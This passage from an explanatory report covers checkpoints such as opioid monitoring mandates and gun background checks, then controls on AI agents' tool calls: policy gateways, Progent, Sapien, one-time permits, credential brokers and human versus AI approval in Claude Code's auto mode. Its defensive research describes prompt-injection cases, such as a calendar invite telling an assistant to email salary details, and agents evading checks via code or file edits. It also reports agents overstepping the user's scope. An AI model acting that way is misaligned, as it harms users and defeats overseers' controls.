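The voluntary programs had no detectable effect on the quantity of opioids that patients obtained. The only two significant results for them pointed towards more shopping around. The requirement to look had these effects:

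| Measure, per half-year | Change with the requirement |
|---|---|
| Patients taking any opioid | −2.4% |
| Opioid users with overlapping prescriptions for the same drug | −6% |
| Opioid users with more than seven months' supply | −5% (weaker evidence) |
| Opioid users with a very high average daily dose | No change |
| Opioid users with five or more prescribers | −8% |
| Opioid users with five or more pharmacies | −16% |
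| Opioid users with four or more visits to a new doctor | −14% |
| Opioid users with an opioid poisoning | No significant change |

States that adopt a strict rule may differ from the others in ways that would have changed prescribing anyway, so Buchmueller and Carey ran further tests. The two groups of states had mostly followed similar trends beforehand, although pharmacy shopping may have begun to fall slightly before the rules took effect. Leaving out any one of the ten states barely changed the results. The requirement also did not affect prescriptions for statins or antidepressants, which might have changed if doctors in those states were becoming more cautious about all drugs. These results are fairly good evidence that the check worked because it was compulsory.

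The scope of the duty also mattered. Nevada, Delaware and Ohio required doctors to check the database only if they already suspected the patient. Five other states, including New York and Kentucky, required a check for every patient, and these broader laws seem to have reduced excessive quantities by more. That makes sense, since a doctor who already suspects the patient needs the database least.

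Some patients got around the checks. States did little to share their data with each other, and after a state introduced the requirement, its residents got more of their opioids from prescribers in other states, although the evidence for this is weaker. But the study found little sign that the checks kept opioids from people who needed them. Cancer patients became more likely to receive large quantities, perhaps because doctors who had seen a clean record felt more comfortable prescribing them.

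It is much less clear whether the requirement saved lives. Patients who shopped around were more likely to suffer a poisoning, but poisonings didn't measurably fall when shopping did. Poisonings are rare, so a modest effect would be hard to detect. Patients may also have found opioids elsewhere, which the data wouldn't show because they record the prescriptions people filled, not what they took.

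Later research hasn't settled this. Neumark and Savych, in *Effects of Opioid-Related Policies on Opioid Utilization, Nature of Medical Care*, found that the requirement also reduced opioid use among injured workers. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* links mandatory programs to about 519 fewer deaths from natural opioids and 123 fewer from methadone per 300 million people. It links policies that only gave access to the database to similar reductions, but also to 380 more deaths from synthetic opioids. The same study links laws that widened access to naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, to more overdose deaths. States may have passed those laws because deaths were already rising, and the figures for monitoring programs could be distorted in the same way.

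*Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, concludes that the programs fail to reduce overdoses and push people towards the black market. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*, published in 2025, describes the research on fatal overdoses as mixed. The disagreement is mostly about substitution. The check is meant to prevent overdoses but controls only prescriptions, and people can also overdose on drugs that no doctor prescribed. In the cost model, stopping a harmful prescription saves less than L if the patient buys heroin instead.

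### When time runs out on the check

Background checks on gun buyers in the United States are an example of a checkpoint that can fail open. Federal law bars certain people, such as convicted felons, from having guns. To enforce this, a licensed dealer must ask the FBI, or a state agency in some states, to check a buyer's records before handing over the gun. According to *Background Check Procedures*, a guide from the gun control group Giffords, more than 90% of checks produce an answer within minutes, but about 4% take more than three business days. After three business days, federal law usually lets the dealer complete the sale without an answer.

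The FBI keeps working on the check and sometimes finds that the buyer wasn't allowed to have the gun. It then asks the ATF, the federal firearms agency, to get the gun back. The FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024) counts 116,587 denials in 2023, of which 3,139, or 2.7%, potentially required a retrieval. *Fast Facts* (2021), from the gun industry's trade association, NSSF, puts the 2,898 referrals in 2019 at 0.01% of all checks. That percentage is tiny mainly because most gun buyers are legally allowed to buy one. The 2.7% figure is more useful for judging the three-day default because it roughly measures the share of prohibited buyers who get through.

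Even that figure is probably too low, because it counts only checks that the FBI eventually finished. In 2025, 258,608 checks were still open after three business days, and Giffords calculates from FBI data that almost 74% of them never got a reported final decision. Some of those buyers had cancelled. But if prohibited buyers collected guns at the same rate in the unfinished cases as in the finished ones, there would have been about 6,400 sales to prohibited buyers on top of the 2,232 that the FBI referred. This is a rough guess, since the two groups may differ.

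NSSF gives a much smaller figure for 2019, with 0.7% of delayed checks never resolved after an investigation of nearly three months. The two sources cover different years and different groups of checks, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap. The FBI eventually deletes its records of unresolved checks, which makes the discrepancy harder to resolve. In Roll Call's *FBI never completes hundreds of thousands of gun checks* (2019), the president of the gun control group Brady said there was "no way of knowing" how many of these sales went to prohibited buyers.

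The checks that run out of time are also riskier than average. In 2022, delayed checks were more than four times as likely to involve a prohibited buyer, according to Giffords. A clean record takes seconds to clear, but an assault record may not show whether the victim was the buyer's partner, which can determine whether the conviction bars the sale. The FBI then has to ask a court or police department and wait for a reply. Brady's *The Enhanced Background Checks Act of 2019* reports that 30% of denials for domestic violence misdemeanors between 2006 and 2015 took longer than three business days. In the cost model, p is higher among the sales that the FBI can't decide quickly, so releasing them by default lets through a riskier group of buyers.

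The best-known case is the murder of nine worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. The killer had bought a pistol before his background check was finished, because the sale could go ahead after three business days without an answer. Giffords maintains that he should have failed the check because of his drug use. The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* notes that nobody has established whether his arrest record would have barred the sale. It's therefore uncertain whether a finished check would have stopped the sale.

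Failing closed can also block eligible buyers. In 2023 the FBI received 22,615 challenges from people it had refused, and by the end of the year it had overturned 6,263 of those refusals. The most common reason was that fingerprints showed the buyer was not the person in the record. An indefinite hold could also make an eligible buyer wait for months because a court never answers a letter. Gun rights supporters object to longer waits as a burden on lawful buyers, and argue for faster and more accurate checks instead. Better records would raise d and lower f, so both sides have reason to want them.

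Colorado, Florida, Oregon and Utah hold the sale until the check clears, while Delaware lets the dealer go ahead after 25 days and California after 30. Dealers may also choose to wait, as Walmart does. A federal law passed in 2022 extends the wait to as much as ten business days for buyers under 21 if the first search turns up a possible problem. Giving more time to suspicious cases seems better than setting one deadline for everybody, but ten days may still be too short. For one group of 2,519 sales to prohibited buyers, the FBI took an average of 25 business days to reach its decision.

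Prosecution does little to back up the check. Of 9,009 denials that the ATF sent to its field offices in 2023, 14 had led to an indictment by the end of the year. The federal check also has a large bypass, because it doesn't apply to sales between private individuals in the same state. Knowingly selling to a prohibited person is already a crime, as gun rights supporters point out, but a private seller who has run no check will often not know that the buyer is prohibited. Twenty-two states now require checks on at least some of these private sales.

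### When a ban is better

In the cost model, a ban is a checkpoint with d and f both equal to 1. A checkpoint improves on a ban only by telling harmful actions from harmless ones. If no available test can do that, d equals f, and the checkpoint in effect stops actions at random. Stopping a tenth of them at random prevents a tenth of the harm and loses at least a tenth of the value. The law should then ban all of the actions if their harm outweighs their value and allow all of them otherwise, and a checkpoint isn't worth paying for in either case.

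A ban can also be better when the test is good but the harm is very large. The checkpoint in the example missed 28 of every 100 harmful payments. If each harmful payment caused more than about $350,000 of harm instead of $50,000, the missed ones would do more harm than all the harmless payments were worth, and a ban that everybody obeyed would be better. If nobody can reverse or compensate the harm, a legislature may reasonably refuse to accept any misses, even if a checkpoint would do better on average. The argument for a ban is weaker when the harmless uses matter a great deal. States could have banned opioid prescriptions, but many people with cancer or recovering from surgery would have suffered badly.

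A ban can be easier to enforce than a checkpoint. An inspector can see fairly easily whether a shop stocks a forbidden chemical, but has to rely largely on the shop's own records to find out whether it properly checked every buyer. If the only available gatekeepers profit from letting actions through and nobody can supervise them closely, the check may become a formality, and a ban, though cruder, is more likely to work.

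The lack of a good test may be temporary. The US used to have a presumption against licensing advanced AI chips for China, which came close to a ban. The strongest argument for it was that officials couldn't tell from paperwork what a chip would compute after it arrived. The laboratory tests introduced with case-by-case review can verify what a chip can do, but officials still have to rely largely on the buyer's word about who will use it.

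## Where can an AI agent's actions be intercepted?

An AI agent changes things outside itself by sending requests to other software, so a checkpoint can be placed anywhere along a request's path.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop for $80 back on a broken lamp, and the shop's AI agent handles the message. The model looks up the order and produces a tool call with the refund tool's name, the order number, the amount and a reason. The software that runs the agent reads the call and sends it on, perhaps through a gateway, a server between the shop's agents and the tools they use. The request also needs a credential, such as a digital token, to show that the shop may use this payment account. The payment company then checks the credential, records the refund and sends the money.

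Until the payment company changes its records, somebody can stop the refund. The table shows who could stop it and how a request might get past them.

| Place | Information available | What a check there can stop | Who controls it | Remaining bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The conversation and the proposed call | The proposal | The AI company | A different model, or software that acts without a model |
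| Software that runs the agent | The task, earlier steps and the material the agent has read | Any call that it passes on | The shop or its software supplier | Programs that the agent runs outside this software |
| Gateway | The tool, the amount and the credential | Any call that goes through it | The shop or its cloud company | A direct connection to the payment company |
| Issuer of credentials | Who wants access, to what and for how long | Any request that needs a new credential | The shop's security staff or the payment company | Credentials already in circulation, and misuse of valid ones |
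| Receiving service | The account, past refunds and the requested change | The refund itself | The payment company | Another service that can produce the same effect |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on controlling such requests. It finds that a check close to the record can enforce its decision better than one close to the model, but has less information about the task, often little more than a credential. The SEC faced a similar trade-off in choosing between brokers, who knew the customer, and exchanges, which received every order.

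Model providers can train their models to ignore malicious instructions, but Surapani and colleagues treat this as only a useful first filter, because it makes a bad request less likely without ruling it out. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. According to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), the success rate of repeated attacks approaches 100% against model-based guardrails, but levels off at whatever the rules allow against a sound check that applies fixed rules.

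### The same request at different places

Surapani and colleagues give an example of how much the location matters. A user asks an assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains text instructing the assistant to email the user's salary details to an outside address. An attack that plants instructions in material an agent will read is called prompt injection.

A guard next to the model can block the email, but it can't detect that the invitation prompted it unless other software supplies that history. A check built into the email tool has the outside address, so it could refuse all outside recipients, but that would also block emails the user wants to send. A gateway at the email service has the same problem, since the request arrives with a valid credential. The software that runs the agent is in the best position to decide, because it can record that the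 user asked only for a summary and that the address came from an invitation. But if a request bypasses that software, only the email service can refuse it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several places.

Credential checks alone don't prevent an agent from misusing its access. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards, considers OAuth 2.1, a draft standard for giving software access to accounts. A service that uses it can confirm that an agent's token is valid and covers the type of request, but can't detect whether an attacker's text has caused the agent to use the token on the wrong target. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy because it uses its real authority on the attacker's behalf.

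The service may be unable to identify the person an agent is working for. On Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, every call goes through a permission check, but the credential identifies the agent's role, not that person. Surapani and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems. As of August 2026, they found no standard that ensures every agent's calls pass an independent check.

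### Rules for a tool call

Vendors already sell some of these checkpoints. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a March announcement from Amazon's cloud business, describes a gateway that checks each request against the customer's rules before it can reach a tool. The rules are separate from the agent's code, so security staff can change them without rewriting the agent.

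Customers write the rules in a policy language called Cedar, or in plain English that the service converts to Cedar. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits a refund only if the user is "John" and the amount is below $500. AWS refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents a similar approach, the Open Agent Passport, as an open specification with working software. The passport is a signed document listing what an agent may do and within what limits. Under the refund policy, a request must include an amount, a currency and a reason code. The system refuses the request if the amount exceeds the limit or if the currency or reason isn't on the list. It fails closed, so it also refuses requests when the passport has expired or a policy is missing. An operator can make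 it fail open during development or migration, but the log records that choice.

Fixed rules suit an agent that only handles refunds. They are harder to write for a general assistant, which should send money when the user asks for a refund but not when the user asks for a summary of their inbox. Two research systems therefore use a language model to write a new policy for each task and ordinary software to enforce it.

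*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that each name a tool and set conditions on its inputs. In the lamp example, the first policy might let the agent look up order 1042 and refund only that order. Progent applies the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent the reason, and the agent can try something else.

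The policy can change as the agent learns more. Once the agent has read the order, the model that writes the policy may propose capping the refund at $80. It may also propose letting the agent send email, perhaps because a planted instruction has fooled it. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent automatically accepts a new policy P′ only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. A solver, a program that can prove statements of this kind, makes the comparison. The $80 cap passes, but permission to send email is an expansion, which takes effect only if a person or a preset rule approves it. In one set of tests, 6% of the updates were expansions.

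*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Google researchers, also takes the order of actions into account. In its example, a user asks an assistant to refund the person who sent them money last week. The assistant doesn't know who that is, or how much they sent, until it reads the list of transactions. A simple list of permitted tools would let it send any amount to anyone. Sapien's policy makes it read the transactions first, and then allows a payment only to a sender, and for an amount, that appears in them. In general, Sapien allows a call only if the calls so far, followed by that call, form the beginning of a sequence that the policy permits.

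Progent and Sapien both write the first policy before the agent reads anything an attacker could have planted. This protects users from outside attackers, but a shop also has to protect itself from its customers. If the shop treated a customer's message as the user's request, the customer could ask for an $800 refund on an $80 lamp, and a policy based on that request would allow it. The shop therefore needs limits that no request can change. Progent lets it set these as generic policies, which take priority over the rules for a particular task. Sapien doesn't check the request itself and leaves that to other controls.

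### Approving one exact action

An approval is of little use if someone can change the action afterwards. Dynamic linking deals with this for electronic payments by tying the approval to one amount and one payee. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents' actions in general.

Faramesh first puts each request into a standard form, so that two requests that differ only in the order of their fields count as the same action. It then computes a hash, a short code that will almost certainly change if any part of the action does. If the policy allows the action, Faramesh issues a signed permit that contains the hash, the version of the policy, a fingerprint of the relevant records and an expiry time. The software that carries out actions releases action a at time t only if

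h(a) = h₀, v = v₀, s = s₀ and t ≤ T

where h₀, v₀ and s₀ are the hash, policy version and fingerprint in the permit, v and s are the current version and fingerprint, and T is the expiry time. If the amount changes from $80 to $800, the hash no longer matches. The fingerprint matters because a refund that was right at noon may be wrong an hour later if another employee has already refunded the order. The drawback is that in a busy system, an unimportant change to the records could also cancel the permit and force another check.

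In Fatmi's tests, Faramesh refused or postponed the action all 200 times that the check timed out or an operator had switched the system off. When 64 processes working at once sent it a million copies of one request, it never let the action happen twice. Preventing duplicates is useful, given the trouble that duplicate orders caused at Citigroup.

In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a specification in which each approval can lead to a permit that works only once. The policy can also require evidence, which for the lamp might be a record that the customer has returned it. Missing, expired or contradictory evidence prevents approval. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same permit at once, and exactly one succeeded. These tests show that the software follows the specification, but whoever installs it must still make sure that there is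 no other route to the payment.

### Attacks stopped, tasks finished and time added

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these tests, every expansion was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

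Tiffany and colleagues used a stricter test for Sapien. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the policy still allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Their results therefore aren't comparable with Progent's, which also benefited from the model's own resistance to most of the attacks. They used AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks involving 32 applications. The table compares Sapien against using no policy and against using an allowlist of the tools the agent may use for the task.

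| Measure | No policy | Allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks ruled out | 0% | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed, out of 97 | Baseline | 0–2 fewer | 1–5 fewer |
| AgentDojo: average time per task | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |
| Toolathlon: attacks ruled out | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Toolathlon: average time per task | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

The AgentDojo ranges cover four models, and the Toolathlon figures are for one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four models also attempted a sample of 20 Toolathlon tasks. They succeeded in 43 of 80 attempts with Sapien and 45 of 80 without it. Sapien ruled out 62.5% to 85% of the attacks on those tasks, depending on the model.

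The allowlist did much worse on Toolathlon because the attacks there misuse tools that the task needs. A shop's refund agent is open to the same kind of attack because it can't do its job without its refund tool. The AgentDojo results therefore probably overstate how well a checkpoint would protect the shop.

Sapien added 131 seconds, or about 24%, to an average Toolathlon task. Writing the policy took 148 seconds on average, but the agent then finished in fewer steps, which offset some of that time. Comparing calls with fixed rules took less than a millisecond per step. A shop that reused the same refund policy every day would avoid most of the delay.

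The checks also stopped some legitimate work. The model that writes Sapien's policies has to guess what the data will look like, and one policy required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, the agent recovered from 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, the agent failed 11 of the 20 tasks in which Sapien refused a call, usually because it had no other way to make the change. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* likewise attributes most of the lost work under fixed rules to incomplete policies.

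The Open Agent Passport was tested in a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of attempts succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 did, but that policy gave the agent no permissions and a spending limit of $0, so it amounted to a ban. The contest shows that persuading the agent doesn't override fixed rules, but not whether the rules can separate legitimate transfers from unauthorized ones. The median decision took 53 milliseconds, excluding the customer's network delay. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software.

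Fatmi measured a median of 2.24 milliseconds for Faramesh on a single computer, but didn't test whether agents could still finish their tasks. Speed probably isn't the main obstacle to any of these checks, since even 53 milliseconds is short compared with the time a model takes to choose its next action.

### When the agent can run code

All these rules work best with narrow tools. A tool for sending money has separate fields for the payee and the amount, which are easy to check. A tool that runs any program the agent writes has a single field for the program, and a simple rule can't determine everything the program will do. Tiffany and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the general tool for running Python programs and requiring Sapien's policies to restrict terminal commands, so their results may not apply to agents that run code freely.

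An agent that can write programs may be able to produce the same effect in many ways. If one of its programs contacts the payment company directly, the check on the refund tool never runs. Progent has a related gap when it runs as a proxy, a separate program that relays the agent's calls, because the proxy doesn't cover tools built into the agent. Developers can close this gap by adding Progent to the agent's own code, but a user who has bought a finished agent may not be able to do that.

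An agent's programs can be run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files and network addresses they can reach. Uchibeke cites guidance from Nvidia that recommends full virtualization, because an application can't track what another program does after starting it. A sandbox could let the agent's programs contact only the gateway, but it can't evaluate the requests it lets out. Surapani and colleagues point out that a sandbox may stop a program from deleting files but can't determine whether the user wanted to send an email.

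A better approach is to put the final check where the effect occurs and to keep the credentials away from the agent. Whatever program the agent writes, the refund doesn't happen until the payment company accepts the request, which it won't do without a valid credential. The shop then only has to know who holds the credentials, which is much easier than predicting every program the agent might write.

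*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) presents a formal model of a system in which only the component that changes a record holds the credentials to do so, and it needs a signed approval to act. The paper's argument that the system records every change relies on this arrangement. A preliminary prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to a simple task.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes vaults that store credentials separately from the agent's code, but finds that developers still handle secrets in ad hoc ways. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) says that today's agents get broad credentials that someone could copy and use elsewhere, and proposes keeping the keys in hardware. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, propose a broker, a trusted program that uses the secret to carry out actions the agent requests, so the agent never sees the password or key. They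 have built a prototype but have only planned its security tests.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a broker that creates a temporary credential for each approved action. The credential lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, and 15 minutes on AWS, the shortest period available there. A program can do a lot in 15 minutes, so the other restrictions matter more than the expiry time. The credential covers only the approved operation on the approved resource, and the broker refuses a second request using the same approval.

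None of this helps if the agent can find another credential, such as an old key left in a shared folder. The shop also has to define the effect broadly enough, because a check that covers only refunds would still let the agent cost the shop money by issuing store credit or sending replacement lamps.

### Harmless steps that add up

An agent with a limit of $100 per refund could still issue fifty refunds of $80. Uchibeke acknowledges that the first version of the Open Agent Passport can miss this because it checks each call separately. A draft of the next version adds running totals, and a spending mandate with a total budget works the same way. But a running total has to cover all the agents that draw on the same money. If two agents at the shop keep separate counts, each could approve a refund for the same lamp. The payment company is better placed to notice because it receives both requests.

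Totals don't help when the steps are of different kinds. An agent may have good reason to read a confidential file and good reason to email a supplier, but doing one after the other could leak the file. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a checkpoint that records the session, so that the policy can block messages to outsiders after the agent has read confidential material. Tallam has tested the part that makes decisions, but not the full system with a working agent.

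In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), each policy is a fixed function of the agent's steps so far and its proposed next action, and the system evaluates the policy before the action happens. Because the same inputs always give the same answer, an auditor can later reproduce the decision. Uchibeke reports that PCAS, a system that records which earlier steps led to each action, raised compliance with policies from 48% to 93% across several leading models, which is some evidence that this approach works.

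A checkpoint can also track where information came from. Surapani and colleagues describe systems that label data as private or untrusted and keep those labels attached as the agent uses the data. The shop could then refuse any refund whose payee came from a customer's email. CaMeL, another research system, works out the steps from the user's request, so text the agent reads later can't add new ones. Labels are harder to preserve when a model summarizes several documents, because software can't easily tell which document influenced which sentence.

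Even these methods solve only part of the problem. An assistant that a user has allowed to read their calendar, location and email may work out a relationship that none of the three reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanisms against seven requirements. The only requirement that no family fully met was limiting what an agent can learn by combining permitted steps. A law that mandated a checkpoint against every harmful combination would therefore require something nobody yet knows how to build. Requiring limits on particular totals and sequences would be more realistic.

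### Correct in form, wrong in meaning

A refund can satisfy every rule and still be a mistake. For example, an $80 refund for a lamp may match an existing order and have the reason code "damaged" even though the lamp works perfectly. Similarly, an airline that checks for an export confirmation number can't tell from the number whether the filing is accurate.

Sapien's main weakness in the tests was attacks that depend on meaning, usually the content of a file or message that the agent wrote. These made up 82% of the attacks it failed to rule out on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* also finds that most of the harm that gets past a sound fixed check comes from manipulation that stays within the rules.

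Sometimes a better release condition can replace a judgment about meaning with a question of fact. Software can check whether the warehouse has received the lamp, whether the refund exceeds the original payment and whether the money is going back to the same card, but it can't judge whether a customer's story is sincere. Wu and colleagues propose evidence requirements that would suit this approach. They don't claim that these requirements prove the evidence is true, so the shop still depends on the warehouse to inspect the lamp and record its condition honestly.

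To check text, Sapien can ask a second model a narrow question, such as whether an email accurately summarizes a document. The second model receives only the material it needs to answer, and its answer can only restrict what the fixed rules already allow. If an attacker fools the second model, the email can still go only to the permitted recipient. These questions added 1.4 to 3.5 seconds to an average AgentDojo task. In their security test, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker could fool the second model every time, so the results don't reflect any protection it adds.

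The shop can also limit how much its remaining mistakes cost. It might let the agent refund up to $100 immediately and hold anything larger until the goods come back. A dishonest customer could still get an $80 refund for a working lamp, but would have to send the goods back before getting an $8,000 refund.

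## Should a person or a program decide at the checkpoint?

Suppose the shop's agent proposes the $8,000 refund, the rules hold it until the goods come back, and the customer writes that the courier has lost them. A fixed rule can't settle this well. An employee can phone the courier, look at the customer's past orders and decide whether to risk paying the refund. The employee can also explain the decision and be held accountable for it.

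*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives a more general reason for having people supervise agents as they work. Developers build agents for tasks nobody has specified in advance, so they can't list and test every sequence of actions. Reviewing only the finished work misses some errors, and it comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible.

These are good reasons to involve a person somewhere, but they don't show that a person should approve every action. An agent can propose hundreds of actions a day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how people who try to keep up develop automation bias, trusting the program's output too readily and no longer forming their own view. They also develop decision fatigue, often called approval fatigue in this setting. Repeated requests wear them down until they approve by reflex, much as Citigroup's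 trader dismissed hundreds of warnings at once.

### How people answer approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval before most file edits and commands. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, but they may do so just because they prefer a different design. It's more telling that about 62% of users had either used the setting that skips all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

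Approval prompts can leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the file.

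*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a reviewer benefits from better information. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

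Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
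| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from organizing those facts is uncertain, because only 20 people used each display. Even with the best display, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description. They would probably do worse in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe.

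Asking less often doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of those seven. For another group, an AI model screened the actions first and flagged only ten for approval, including all seven that went beyond the task. This group still approved 46% of those seven.

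Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and the tasks involved no real money or messages. Some approvals were also reasonable, since many users wouldn't mind an assistant calling the airport to confirm a flight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that artificial tasks are a common weakness of this research.

### Anthropic's trial

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a check by a second AI model. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in starting mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

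To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers thought they were joining a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a "clearly dangerous command", and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

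The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that only one of them stopped, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, although people who get through 50 prompts may also be the ones who click fastest.

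The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, but Anthropic was testing its own product. It didn't define "clearly dangerous" or publish the commands, so outsiders can't check whether they were the kind that auto mode catches best. It also gave no false-stop rate for the trial, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

The testers had little reason to be careful, either. Their code wasn't at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. An engineer about to change a live customer database would probably read the prompt more closely. The trial measured how often people notice one unexpected danger in a series of routine requests, but it didn't measure how well a careful reviewer handles a few important ones. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems.

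The announcement also compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation that it resists planted instructions.

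Some independent evidence on other kinds of danger is less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason is that it doesn't review edits to files inside the project, and agents often used such edits to get the same effect as a command. Among the actions it did review, it missed 70% of those that went too far and stopped 32% of the acceptable ones.

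Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives much better figures for the early version in ordinary use. That version stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees, which Anthropic counts as false stops, and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. The two results are compatible because a check that recognizes an obviously destructive command may still do badly when the user's instructions are vague.

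### Whose mistakes overlap?

A second reviewer is most useful if it catches what the first one misses. If two reviewers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful actions and their errors are independent, both miss a share

m₁ × m₂

If auto mode's misses and the testers' misses had been independent in Anthropic's trial, both would have missed about 100 of the 1,053 commands (0.11 × 0.864 × 1,053), but they both missed 110. The testers caught only 5% of the commands auto mode missed, compared with 13.6% of all the commands, perhaps because those commands were also harder for people to recognize. Adding the testers after auto mode would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

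The reviewer's errors should also be independent of the agent's. Otherwise, whatever misled the agent may mislead the reviewer as well.

| Reviewer | What it can judge | How it errs | Are its errors independent of the agent's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Amounts, payees, file locations, the order of steps | Blocks cases that nobody foresaw and allows harm that satisfies the rules | Mostly, because the agent can't argue with them, but it may find a gap in them |
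| AI reviewer | Whether an action fits the request | Misreads vague permission, or misses harm that isn't in the text it reads | Partly, because a similar model may misread the same instruction in the same way |
| Person | Purpose, exceptions and facts from outside the computer | Approves by habit, gets tired or trusts a recommendation | Yes, if they look at separate evidence, but less so if they rely on the agent's summary |

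Anthropic designed auto mode to address this problem by showing the reviewing model the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and most planted text never reaches the reviewer. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that the early version failed to block and found that the reviewer had usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An agent can easily make the same mistake, since both are interpreting the same vague instruction.

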